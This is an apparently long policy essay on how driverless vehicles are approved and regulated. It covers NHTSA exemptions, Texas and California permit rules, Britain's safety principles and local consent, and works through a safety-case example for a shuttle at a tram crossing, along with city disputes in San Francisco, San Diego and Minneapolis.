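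The exemption also gave NHTSA power over Zoox that it lacks over companies that do not apply for one. The agency could judge the application only on the vehicle, comparing its brakes and visibility with those of a car that meets the standards, but it could attach conditions. Zoox must file additional reports on matters such as crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote staff in the United States and publish a map of where its cars run. The NHTSA (2026) notice granting the exemption also provides for "Operational Authorizations", which can expand as the driving technology matures. If a serious safety problem appears, the agency can withdraw the exemption.

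A company that certifies its own car does not have to meet the conditions attached to the exemption. It must still report certain crashes, as NHTSA has required of all makers and operators of automated driving systems since 2021. Rob Grant, a former executive at the ride-hailing company Lyft and two driverless-vehicle developers, told Axios that the ruling helps Tesla because NHTSA has now put on record that driving performance is not central to meeting the standards. Cathy Chase, who leads a road safety group, objected that there was no evidence yet that the vehicles were safe.

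### Texas: from no permission to a signed statement

States can require more than the federal government does, but for years Texas required very little. From 2017, its law allowed a car to drive itself with nobody inside if it could obey traffic law, had a data recorder, met federal standards, and was registered and insured. The law also barred cities and state agencies from adding their own rules. Companies therefore decided for themselves when to remove the safety driver.

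The Texas Legislature changed this in 2025 with *S.B. No. 2807*, which requires companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver to get authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The requirement took effect on May 28, 2026, and brought at least one immediate benefit, the first official count of robotaxis in the state. Waymo had registered 577 vehicles and Tesla 42, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026).

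To get authorization, a company signs a statement that its vehicles meet the old conditions and can bring themselves to a safe stop if the driving system fails. It also certifies that it has given the state police a plan telling firefighters and other emergency crews how to deal with the vehicles. If the application is complete, the department "shall approve" it. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* confirms that there is no fee and that authorizations do not expire. The company does not have to submit a safety case or driving records, so the law demands much less than one that would admit any bus with 50,000 clean trips.

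The statement must say that the driving system complies with federal law, including the vehicle safety standards. But the maker itself certifies compliance with those standards. For a car like the Cybercab, the federal certificate and the state authorization both depend on the company's word, and if the certificate turned out to be false, part of the statement behind the authorization would be false too.

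Stopping a service takes longer than starting one. If the department finds that a vehicle is unsafe and endangers the public, which the law ties to death or serious injury, it must send the company a notice with its evidence and allow a reasonable time for repairs. The company can end the matter by fixing the fault and certifying the repair. If it does nothing, the department issues a decision. The company then has ten days to request a review, and the department has ten days to complete it. A suspension takes effect only after that. The company can then demand a hearing, and if the state fails to hold one in time, the company automatically regains its authorization.

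By contrast, the department can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork. The slower procedure for dangerous cars protects companies from a panicky or hostile official, but it also lets a company that disputes a fault keep operating for the repair period and up to 20 days more. Police can still enforce traffic law, but ticketing one car does not stop the rest of the fleet.

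The Texas law does settle who answers for the car. While the driving system is engaged, it is legally the operator. Any traffic ticket goes to the company holding the authorization, so an injured person at least knows which company to approach first.

### What Congress and NHTSA may change

Two changes in federal law would help companies that want to deploy early. One would raise the limit of 2,500 exempted vehicles a year. The other would extend preemption, the power of a higher level of government to bar a lower one from making its own rules. The 2017 House bill that failed in the Senate would have made both changes, raising the limit in stages to 100,000. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in 2026, again proposes a higher limit and tighter restrictions on the states. Neither change was law when NHTSA approved Zoox, so the 2,500 limit applied.

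NHTSA can do a good deal without Congress. It is rewriting the standards that assume a human driver, and its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* suggests that exemptions for individual vehicles may then become unnecessary. In the same announcement, NHTSA starts a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first federal standards on how well the vehicles drive, and names a single national standard as the goal. The law already stops states from setting a different standard for any aspect of performance that a federal standard covers, so the new standards could override some state rules without a new act.

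If NHTSA removes the rule about brake pedals in 2027 but does not finish a driving standard until 2030, a car without a steering wheel would need no exemption and face no federal test of its driving for three years. The agency would also lose the conditions it was able to impose on Zoox. During those years, a state permit would be the only official check before service, and in Texas that means the signed statement.

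### People are hurt before liability acts

Supporters of early deployment argue that liability helps prevent crashes, because a company that expects to pay for a crash spends money to avoid it. Lawsuits still begin only after somebody is hurt, and damages can't undo a death. But supporters point out that people get hurt under every policy, including one that keeps human drivers on the road while officials continue their review.

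Both replies are sound under certain conditions, which the economist Steven Shavell set out in 1984 when he compared liability with safety regulation. Liability works better than regulation when companies know more about the risk than regulators do, and it saves the cost of checking everybody in advance. It works worse when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or might never be sued for it.

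Robotaxi companies clearly know more than regulators, but their ability to pay for harm varies. A start-up with $50 million, for example, might be able to launch now with a one in ten chance of a fleet-wide fault causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $50 million, but the start-up can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $5 million. If fixing the fault first would cost it $20 million in lost revenue, launching looks like the better financial choice. Under the same law, a company as rich as Alphabet would face the full $50 million and wait.

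Compulsory insurance could close this gap, since an insurer that would have to pay the $500 million would insist on seeing the tests. Texas requires insurance, but only at the minimums it sets for ride-hailing drivers. Those minimums are suited to a crash involving one car, and fall well short of what a fault shared by several hundred cars could cost. Texas also lets companies insure themselves, in which case no outside insurer examines the system.

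Liability is weakest for harm that is too small to take to court or that nobody can prove. If a robotaxi hits a parked car, the owner will file a claim and the company will pay. But a cyclist who gives up riding to work after three close passes has nobody to sue. And if a robotaxi stalls across a junction and holds up a fire engine for four minutes, the family whose house burned would have to show how much of the damage the delay caused.

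## The case for approval by an expert regulator first

Supporters of prior approval want a public authority to approve each system before it carries the public. A lawsuit over a delayed fire engine comes only after the fire, so they want someone to check for such risks beforehand. They accept that makers know their own machines best, but they want the authority to have engineers who can read a maker's evidence and find the weak points while fixing a mistake still takes only time.

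Most countries already require an expert regulator to approve new medicines and airliners before they can be used. A drug company can't start selling a pill just by promising to compensate anyone it harms, even if it could afford to.

The argument requires someone outside the company to examine the safety evidence first, but it doesn't require a high safety threshold. A regulator could agree with RAND's researchers that a car 10 percent safer than the average driver belongs on the road, and approve one as soon as the evidence showed it was that safe.

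### How a safety case works

The main document such a regulator reads is the safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) builds part of one for a self-driving truck whose operating limits exclude heavy snow. Its main claim is that the truck poses no unreasonable risk if it leaves those limits, for instance when a snowstorm begins while it is on the highway. The paper divides this into three smaller claims: the truck measures conditions such as snowfall correctly, it recognizes when those conditions put it outside its limits, and it then stops safely. Evidence, such as test results, supports the smallest claims. The paper also states the context in which the argument holds, including the permitted roads and weather.

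The template they started from had only the first two claims. A truck could satisfy both and still drive on into the blizzard, so they added the third. A gap like that is fairly easy to spot in a written argument but easy to miss in 3,000 pages of test reports, because the reports cover only the tests that were run.

Loba and colleagues warn against collecting evidence first and then writing an argument to fit it. Their example from aviation is a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case already assumed the Nimrod was safe, because the type had flown for decades, and were documenting that conclusion.

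The kind of evidence needed depends on the claim. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) starts with precise rules, such as a minimum following distance. For these, the maker can supply a table of tests, each marked pass or fail, and explain how it chose them. A broader rule, such as causing no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, takes more argument, because the maker has to show which collisions those are before it can show that the system avoids them. Simulation can cover thousands of situations cheaply, but the results count only if the maker also shows that the simulator matches what happens on a track or a road.

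A safety case also has to stay true after launch. The truck's maker could track how often the truck fails to detect heavy snow. If that happened too often, the maker might keep the truck off winter routes or change its sensors, and would then have to revise the safety case.

### A shuttle crosses a tram line

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. The shuttle is 5 meters long, carries 12 people, and crosses a double tram line where there are no signals. The company claims that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk of colliding with a tram there during the day when there is no fog or snow.

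The shuttle must travel 13 meters from the line where it waits to get its rear bumper clear of both tracks. If it accelerates at 1 meter per second squared, which is gentle enough for standing passengers, this takes √(2 × 13 / 1), or about 5.1 seconds. Deciding to go and releasing the brakes takes another second, for a total of 6.1 seconds. The company adds a margin of 2 seconds, so the shuttle may set off only if the next tram is at least 8.1 seconds away. A tram at 30 km/h covers about 67 meters in that time.

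| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle detects every tram by the time it is 67 meters away | In 2,000 test approaches, it detected every tram at 80 meters or more | Trams approach at no more than 30 km/h, and nothing blocks the view |
| It clears the tracks within 6.1 seconds | 300 timed runs on a test track | The street is as level as the test track |
| It waits if there is no room on the far side | 500 simulated traffic queues | Drivers outside the hospital behave like the simulated ones |

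An assessor would probably begin with the assumptions in the right-hand column, because the company has tested only its claims. She might call the tram operator and learn that drivers who are running late take the crossing at 45 km/h. A tram first detected at 80 meters would then arrive in 6.4 seconds, and the shuttle needs 6.1. The test results would still be correct, but the margin would shrink from 2 seconds to 0.3.

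Next she stands at the crossing for an hour and watches two trams pass each other. As the first moves off along the near track, it hides the one approaching on the far track. A shuttle that sets off as soon as the first tram has gone by has not had a clear view of 80 meters. If the company ran its tests on quiet mornings, perhaps none of the 2,000 test approaches involved two trams. At sixty crossings a day, 2,000 approaches equal only about a month of service.

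The table is also missing a row for faults on the tram track. When an automated vehicle develops a fault, it usually stops. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines the low-risk state the vehicle should reach as a "stable, stopped condition". But stopping on a tram track is the worst thing the shuttle could do, and remote assistance can't help if the tram is eight seconds away. The company needs a fourth claim, supported by evidence, perhaps that the shuttle can still roll clear of the tracks after any single fault.

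The best repair may be a signal that warns the shuttle of approaching trams, which would deal with both the late drivers and the hidden tram. The tram operator would have to install it, since the company can't. A regulator could make the signal a condition of approval.

Suppose all of this gets done, and everybody agrees that the shuttle would now hit a tram about once in 400 years. Somebody with the authority to accept that risk for the people on the tram still has to decide whether it is low enough.

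### California's permit

California adopted new rules for such approvals on April 28, 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for one rated at more than 10,000 pounds. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets a lower minimum of 10,000 miles for a shuttle with a top speed between 20 and 25 miles per hour.

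The time needed to cover these distances varies widely between companies. A start-up with one shuttle, averaging 10 miles per hour for ten hours a day, would need 100 days to cover 10,000 miles. Waymo's California fleet covers 50,000 miles in less than four hours. Driving these distances also provides almost no evidence about the risk of death, since human drivers in America travel, on average, about 1,700 times as far as 50,000 miles for each person killed. The mileage rule can screen out a system that is plainly unready, but most of the evidence that a system is safe has to come from the safety case.

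The maker must describe a safety case covering at least 14 areas, including the intended use, operating limits, testing, maintenance, cybersecurity, the company's response to a crash, and remote assistance. For remote assistance, it must give the average and longest delays on the link between staff and vehicle. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* acknowledges that no single engineering standard covers these systems, so the department does not prescribe one. The maker must describe how its evidence supports the safety argument, but it does not have to submit all of that evidence, which the department expects to be "highly technical and voluminous". An assessor in California might therefore read that the shuttle company ran 2,000 test approaches without learning how many involved two trams. She is entitled to ask the company, and the department can also consult outside experts.

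The application also includes data from the road, such as reports of collisions, sudden braking, and vehicles that got stuck in a traffic lane until someone drove or retrieved them. The department no longer requires companies to report every time the automated system was switched off during testing. That count included precautionary takeovers, so a company with cautious safety drivers could look worse than one whose drivers let the car continue.

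Under California's rules, as under the Texas law, the department "shall approve" an application that meets the conditions. Texas requires only a complete set of signed statements, while in California the maker's testing must also satisfy the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". For driverless vehicles, the California department must also give public notice and wait 30 days before approving. It can later restrict or withdraw the permit.

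A company with a permit must apply again before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of service

Each application needs an updated safety case and, for an ordinary car, at least 25,000 test miles. Oddly, a robotaxi company that wants to run an hour later in the evening needs a new approval, but one that replaces its entire driving software does not, as long as none of the seven things on the list changes. The list therefore only partly answers the complaint that permits go out of date. The safety case must cover how the company develops and improves its system, so the department is judging the company's way of working as well as one version of its software.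 It would still make sense to add major software changes to the list and require less testing for small timetable changes.

The rules do little for ordinary bus routes. They allow driverless buses that are rated at up to 14,000 pounds and hold no more than 15 people, if a public body or university runs the service or is a partner in it. A full-size city bus weighs far more than 14,000 pounds even when empty, and its maker cannot get a permit for it.

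The rules may not last in their present form. The law firm Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a union whose members include truck drivers, have promised to sue, and that leading state and federal politicians want to overturn the rules. Covington also thinks federal vehicle standards might preempt some of the design requirements, such as a cabin light that shows when the system is driving.

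### Britain's careful and competent driver

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires approval first, and it specifies in more detail how good the driving must be. The transport secretary, a government minister, must decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, with particular regard to a published statement of safety principles. The Act requires these principles to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer than they would be without these vehicles.

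The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which contains the draft principles, proposes that automated vehicles drive at least as well as a careful and competent human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. When an earlier government suggested the same standard in 2022, 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it. Some critics wanted a higher standard for a machine that never gets tired. The department replies that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured. It also wants to stay in line with a planned United Nations regulation that uses the same benchmark, and it expects that a stricter rule would delay the safety benefits.

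Under the ten draft principles, a self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law, keep control at all times, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, behave predictably, improve safety for everyone, take particular care around vulnerable road users, respond safely to the emergency services, stay within its operating limits, and suit the territory where it runs.

Most of these principles would fit any good driver, but two could change a decision. The principle on improving safety for everyone includes avoiding a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". It would count heavily against driverless buses that cut total injuries but doubled injuries to cyclists. The principle on territory requires any comparison with human drivers to use comparable places and representative British drivers. A company could not rely only on its record from the wide, dry streets of Phoenix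 to show that it was ready for London.

The draft sets no numerical target, such as 50 percent fewer collisions. Britain's pilot services will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision figures will be available only after the minister has decided. The department relies on observable behavior instead, and two government agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use.

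A driving test works for people partly because the examiner can assume that a teenager who brakes for a woman pushing a stroller will also brake for a man pushing a piano. The examiner can't assume the same of software. One classifier, for example, relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. A behavioral test therefore needs an accompanying safety case that explains why good driving in the test should carry over to situations the examiner never saw. The UN regulation would require a safety case for type approval. If countries adopt the regulation, the department expects it to take effect in early 2027.

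The consultation on the principles ran from June 17 to September 2026. ITS UK, a trade body for transport technology, supports the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The UK government does not appear to have published the outcome yet. It plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to its *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), and both Houses must vote for the statement before it takes effect.

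### Nobody has defined "unreasonable"

Covington points out that California's rules never define "unreasonable risk" and leave the department wide discretion. British respondents made a similar complaint about "absence of unreasonable risk", the phrase that engineering standards use. According to the Department for Transport's (2026) companion summary of responses to its 2025 call for evidence, they worried that the phrase is too vague to apply and may conflict with the Act, which uses the term "acceptably safe". One official could approve the shuttle that would hit a tram once in 400 years and another could refuse it, without either misreading the rule. The company would have no way of knowing which official it would get.

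Courts have long decided negligence cases by asking what a reasonable person would have done, and after thousands of published judgments a lawyer can usually predict the answer. A regulator could build up a similar body of decisions, but only if it published its reasons. California's rule on reviewing applications doesn't require the department to explain an approval, so the next applicant may learn only that the last one was approved.

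Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a way to estimate a driving system's total risk as a number. An assessor takes each situation within the system's operating limits, multiplies how often it occurs by the chance of a crash and the harm a crash would do, and adds up the results. The two researchers also describe an attempt to turn "competent" driving into formulas, using expert assessors who ride along and judge how well people drive. So far that work has covered only the distance drivers keep from the car ahead on a highway.

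Even with a complete set of such numbers, someone would still have to choose the limit. The vague wording mostly makes that choice look like a technical finding. In Britain, an elected politician makes the choice by applying principles that Parliament has approved, while in California it is made by a department whose director the governor appoints. Voters can hold both accountable, though less directly in California. A vague test is tolerable if the authority states what risk it accepted and why. Otherwise, the public has to trust an official's private sense of what is reasonable.

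### Slow agencies

Until April 2026, California banned even the testing of driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The trucking company Aurora had been testing in Texas since 2025, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026). California published draft rules in April 2025 and revised them twice before adopting them a year later. Britain has been slower still. Its Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, reported in January 2022, and the safety principles will take effect in 2027 at the earliest.

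Nearly all of that time went into writing rules rather than reviewing vehicles. Once the rules exist, review can go faster. California's department has 30 business days to tell a maker whether its application is complete, and another 30 to list any deficiencies. Britain is also running its pilot scheme before the permanent rules are ready, so companies don't have to wait for Parliament to carry passengers.

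A delay does the most harm when it also delays everything that follows. That is more likely when a rule excludes a whole class of vehicles for years than when a review holds up one company for a few months. Supporters of prior approval should therefore worry more about the full-size autonomous buses that nobody in California can apply to run than about the time the department spends reading safety cases.

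### When the applicant knows more

California's Department of Motor Vehicles is best known for issuing driver's licenses, and the companies it regulates employ many of the world's leading specialists in automated driving. If the department can't judge their work, its approval adds delay and a false sense of security. Some British respondents feared this would happen under their government's plan, which they thought relied too heavily on makers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny. They compared the plan unfavorably with the regulation of medicines.

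Finding a flaw in an argument takes less knowledge than building the system. The assessor at the tram crossing found a wrong assumption, a gap in the tests and a missing claim without reading any code. But she would need a specialist to notice some flaws, such as a simulator that overstates how well the company's sensors work in rain. California can bring in outside experts for this, and the department says contracts will protect the makers' trade secrets. Many of those experts, though, will have worked for one of the companies or hope to.

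Hiring an outsider does not guarantee a careful review either. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser should not have signed it off. Independence did little good without the time and willingness to read the document closely. An authority that wants its approval to be reliable needs a few engineers of its own who can tell whether a consultant has done the work.

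It also needs people who know the place. Regular passengers could have told the company that late trams take the crossing too fast, but an engineer in a distant state capital might never think to ask.

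## The case for giving cities a say

A city runs most of what a robotaxi depends on. Its staff time the signals, mark the lanes, decide where cars may stop and respond to fires. Supporters of local consent think that whoever does this work should be able to refuse the service. Under such a rule, a city or local licensing body must agree before a service starts in its area.

Supporters of a city role mainly point to harms that a state permit doesn't cover. Suppose a company sends 300 empty cars to circle a theater district every night so they are nearby when the shows end. Each car drives well, so the state regulator has no complaint, and theatergoers get a ride within two minutes. But the buses stuck behind the cars run ten minutes late. The bus passengers are not the company's customers, and an official in the state capital may never hear from them, but they can vote out a city council member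 who does nothing.

Cities have also licensed taxis for generations, and many see the right to approve or refuse robotaxis as an extension of that power. Some cities would settle for a regulator that acts on their evidence, while others want a veto.

### San Francisco loses the vote

On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Until then, Cruise could charge for driverless rides only at night and in part of the city, and Waymo could charge only with a safety driver on board.

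The city had objected for months. Its fire department had recorded 55 cases that year of driverless cars obstructing emergency crews. In January, firefighters smashed the window of a Cruise car to stop it from driving over their hoses. In March, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape and into fallen trolleybus wires. Transport officials had logged nearly 600 incidents of all kinds since the spring of 2022, including many cars that stalled in traffic. These counts were rough, because the companies did not have to report every stall and the city relied on emergency calls, bus drivers and social media.

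Fifty-five cases in seven months is about one every four days, a small number for a department that answers hundreds of calls a day. The city was more worried about growth. Ten times as many cars behaving the same way would interfere with crews two or three times a day, and the commission was about to lift the limits on hours and area without capping the number of cars.

San Francisco asked for a gradual expansion of the services, not a ban, and wanted the companies to supply more data about stalled cars as they expanded. Van de Poel's framework for experimental technology recommends a similar approach.

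Supporters thought the state had been careful enough. In July, the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members included both companies, complained in *Council Pushes for Expansion of Autonomous Vehicles to Realize Safety, Environmental Benefits* that the city's concerns had delayed the vote twice, although two state agencies already regulated the cars. After the vote, the council reported in *Council Hails Ruling on Driverless Vehicles in San Francisco* that hundreds of supporters had spoken, many about safety and about people who cannot drive. The city's objections achieved little beyond the two delays.

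John Reynolds, a commissioner and former Cruise lawyer, said the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he believed they could make roads safer. Genevieve Shiroma, who cast the dissenting vote, thought the commission knew too little about how the cars affected emergency crews. Both saw that evidence was lacking, but they disagreed about whether the city or the companies should bear the risk in the meantime.

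The next evening, about ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach neighborhood and blocked traffic. In October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. That crash had little to do with fire engines, so it doesn't prove the city was right about them. A city veto in August would also have kept out Waymo, whose crash rates have since been low. Expansion in steps would have limited the harm either company could do while letting the better one grow.

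After failing to get conditions, the city sought more control. In February 2024, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2024) backed a state bill that would have barred robotaxis from any area until the local government passed an ordinance allowing them, even if both state agencies had already approved them. The bill did not become law.

### San Diego asks for a power it lacks

On September 14, 2026, when Waymo's cars were already on San Diego's streets, the city council unanimously urged the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026), published before the vote, reported that the resolution also supported protections for workers who might lose income to AI and a federal bill on coordination with emergency services.

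The resolution called on the state to "restore" local control. California cities license taxis, but the state's Public Utilities Commission began regulating ride-hailing companies such as Uber in 2013 and later robotaxis as well. The state therefore treats robotaxis more like Uber, and San Diego wants them treated like traditional taxis.

Such a resolution is not binding. According to a Los Angeles City Council committee report (2025), California cities cannot issue permits to these companies or regulate their operation unless state law changes. San Diego's police can still enforce traffic law, and the city can change its parking and loading zones. The city can also protest to the two state agencies, but so can anyone else, and neither agency has to agree.

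The resolution adds political pressure to a campaign that had been building all year. In January, the directors of the region's transit system voted 12 to 1 to oppose expansion without local oversight (Times of San Diego, 2026). They decided to file formal protests against Waymo with both state agencies and asked that communities have the right to vote on whether the cars may operate. In March, the San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board's *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026) urged the city to take a regulatory role so that the new services would not leave disabled and older people worse off. Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, reported new calls for local control in November, after the state's freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station.

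In April 2026, a resolution before the Los Angeles City Council (2026) supported a state bill that would penalize companies up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation. The local government would receive the money, and companies would have to publish monthly figures on stoppages and response times. The state would still decide whether a service may run, but the city would no longer have to collect evidence of stoppages from social media.

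### Minneapolis and the paid monitor

Minnesota has no law on automated vehicles, so it is unclear whether robotaxis may legally operate there. MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) describes two views. Some Minneapolis council members think robotaxis may operate because nothing forbids it. State Senator Scott Dibble, who is drafting a bill on the subject, thinks existing traffic laws already prohibit them because those laws were written for vehicles with drivers. Waymo had been testing in the city since the previous winter with people at the wheel, and had not begun carrying customers.

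In September 2026 the council considered an ordinance that would require companies to get a city license and put a "human monitor" in the driver's seat of every robotaxi. The monitor would need a driver's license and earn at least the minimum wage. At a public hearing on September 22, Abdurshad Mohammed, an Uber and Lyft driver, said he feared losing the income that pays for his family's rent and groceries. Justin Salisbury, who is blind, told the council that drivers sometimes cancel on him without warning and that he might choose a driverless car if he could.

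The evidence on safety was mixed. Some speakers cited Waymo's crash record in other cities. Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the ordinance, pointed to Waymo cars that had caused traffic jams, obstructed emergency crews and passed stopped school buses. Another resident said her own Tesla had once tried to drive her into a 15-foot ditch. Her car needs a driver to supervise it, so her experience is little evidence of how Waymo's software would perform.

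The council passed the ordinance on October 1, the same month it expected a staff report on safety and job losses. Supporters replied that the rules would not take effect until October 2027, leaving a year to revise them.

Mayor Jacob Frey, who wanted the state to take the lead, vetoed the ordinance. He said it made no sense to require a driver in a driverless car, according to KYMA's *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules* (2026). MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) quotes his spokesperson, who called the ordinance a "back door ban" and "a bait for the state to come ...".

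A rough calculation supports the mayor on the first point. Waymo's national figures suggest that one of its cars gives about 18 rides a day. If a car works for 16 hours and its monitor earns a little over $16 an hour, roughly the city's minimum wage, the monitor adds about $14 or $15 to the cost of each ride. The company would pay for sensors as well as a person, while an ordinary taxi needs only the person. Few companies would open a service on those terms. Wonsley and her allies might accept that outcome, since they said openly that they wanted to protect drivers' jobs.

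On October 15 the council failed to override the veto. Seven of its 13 members voted in favor, two short of the nine required, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* gives the vote as 7 to 5. Supporters promised to try again. The same week, neighboring St. Paul took a more cautious first step by asking its planning commission to study possible rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protection.

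Anyone who wants "the city" to decide has to say who speaks for it. In Minneapolis, most of the council wanted the ordinance, but the mayor, whom the whole city elects, did not. San Diego's transit directors suggested a public vote. That would let residents decide directly, but it would reduce a question about routes, hours and fleet sizes to a yes or no.

### A council that can refuse

Great Britain gives local bodies the power that San Diego wants. Since the pilot scheme opened in May 2026, a company that wants to run a taxi-like service in England has needed the consent of every authority that licenses taxis in its area. A bus-like service needs consent only where a public body controls the local bus network through franchising, which means that it plans the routes and hires companies to run them. (For taxi-like services in Scotland and Wales, the devolved governments issue the permits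 under separate arrangements.)

The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), sets out the procedure. It encourages the company to talk to the council before applying. The council has the most influence at this stage because it can later answer only yes or no. If the council wants the cars kept out of a market square on Saturdays, it should say so then. The company next applies to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which acts for the transport secretary. When the agency is content for the application to proceed, it sends the council a formal request.

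The council has six weeks to answer, including the day of the request, so the last day to answer a June 1 request is July 12. If the council misses the deadline or refuses without giving written reasons, it has legally consented. A council whose licensing committee next meets on July 20 could therefore consent to a fleet of robotaxis before the committee meets to discuss it.

If the council refuses in time and gives reasons, the agency cannot grant the permit and the application ends. The law creates no specific right of appeal, but the company could use the council's own complaints procedure or ask a court to decide whether the council acted lawfully.

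The law doesn't list permitted grounds for refusal either. The guidance suggests that councils consider local transport and taxi policy, the area and hours of service, the number of vehicles, where they pick people up, and what they do between journeys, including "empty cruising". The circling cars in the theater district would be a good reason to refuse. A council doesn't have to assess how well the vehicles drive, because national agencies do that.

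A company that wants to add vehicles later must ask for consent again, so a council can insist on growth in steps, as San Francisco wanted to. The council has less power once a service is running. The national agency can restrict, suspend or withdraw a permit without the council's agreement, though it must notify the council and consider its comments.

These rules favor approval, since silence counts as consent and only a refusal requires reasons. They counter officials' tendency to delay when nobody can blame them for it. Residents who oppose a service might fairly ask why the council doesn't have to explain an approval as well.

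A "local" decision can also apply to a large area. Transport for London licenses taxis for the whole capital, so its consent covers nearly nine million people. The borough councils, which look after most of London's streets, have only a right to be consulted, and only if the transport secretary thinks a service is likely to affect them substantially.

In Japan, mayors have a say in whether driverless services may run, but no veto. Under the Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2022, each prefecture's public safety commission issues the permits. Before granting one, it must ask the mayor of every municipality on the route whether the service would improve convenience or welfare for local residents, which is one of the conditions for a permit. The commission must at least ask about the benefit to residents, which nobody had to do for San Francisco.

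### One ride, four cities

The most common objection to local consent is that it would produce a patchwork of rules. A ride along Santa Monica Boulevard from the beach to Hollywood passes through Santa Monica, Los Angeles, Beverly Hills and West Hollywood. If each city independently had an 80 percent chance of allowing robotaxis, the chance that all four would allow them would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Los Angeles County has 88 cities, so a company that wanted to serve all of it would face years of negotiation, which would be harder for a start-up than for Alphabet.

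The objection is strongest against local rules about driving. If one city required robotaxis to wait three seconds at a stop sign and the next required five, the software would have to change its behavior at a boundary other drivers can't see, and nobody would be safer. That is a good reason to have one set of driving rules for a whole state or country, as Britain does.

Local rules about where a service may do business are less disruptive. In many places, a taxi licensed in one city may drop off passengers in a neighboring city but may not pick up new ones there. If robotaxis worked the same way, Beverly Hills could refuse to let them wait for customers on its streets, but it could not stop them from driving through on the way to Hollywood. Local consent in this form would leave gaps in the service but would not split it into disconnected areas.

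Another solution is to give the power to a larger local body. Greater Manchester's ten councils each license their own taxis, so a robotaxi service across the whole area would need ten consents. A driverless bus service would need only one, because a single authority controls the buses. But larger authorities are more like the distant regulator that cities complain about.

### When a state overrules its cities

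Many American states have avoided a patchwork of local rules by preempting them, as Texas did in 2017. The Minnesota legislature considered doing the same in 2026 with House File 3513.

The two sides read that bill differently. The free-market Reason Foundation's *Minnesota House File 3513 strikes an appropriate balance on autonomous vehicle regulation* praised the bill's statewide policy, saying it would preserve the traditional authority of local governments and airports on a nondiscriminatory basis. Under that rule, a city could presumably close a street to all cars but not to driverless cars alone. The bill would also have required companies to report collisions, carry insurance and give the state a plan for dealing with emergency crews. Writing for the City of Minneapolis, Huser (2026) objected that one section would bar cities from "any regulation" of the vehicles. He argued that robotaxis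 provide much the same service as taxis, so cities need similar authority over them, including licenses and fees. The legislature did not pass a law, although members of both parties agreed the state needed one.

The best argument for state preemption is that a city's refusal to allow robotaxis affects people who can't vote there, such as a man in a suburb who can't drive and needs to reach a hospital downtown. This resembles the argument for local consent, which is that a robotaxi service affects people who don't use it, such as passengers on a bus it delays. The state legislature represents both the man and the bus passengers.

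That argument works only if the state weighs the interests of both. A legislature that bars local rules but sets careful ones of its own moves the decision to a wider group of voters. Texas set hardly any rules of its own until May 2026, so the companies made the decision there.

Frey's warning about bait shows how the prospect of preemption can influence a city even before a state adopts it. If a council passes the strictest rule it can, companies may use that rule as an example to persuade the legislature, but if the council waits, the cars may arrive first. Frey's preference for state action is also more compatible with the city's letter than it may appear, because a mayor can want the state to judge how the cars drive and the city to keep the power to license the businesses that run them.

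### Protecting the people who drive now

Opponents of local consent suspect that cities would use it to protect existing drivers from competition, and supporters of the Minneapolis ordinance openly said they wanted to do so. A city's drivers have a strong reason to attend a hearing, but the people who would gain from a new service may not know it, and many of them live elsewhere.

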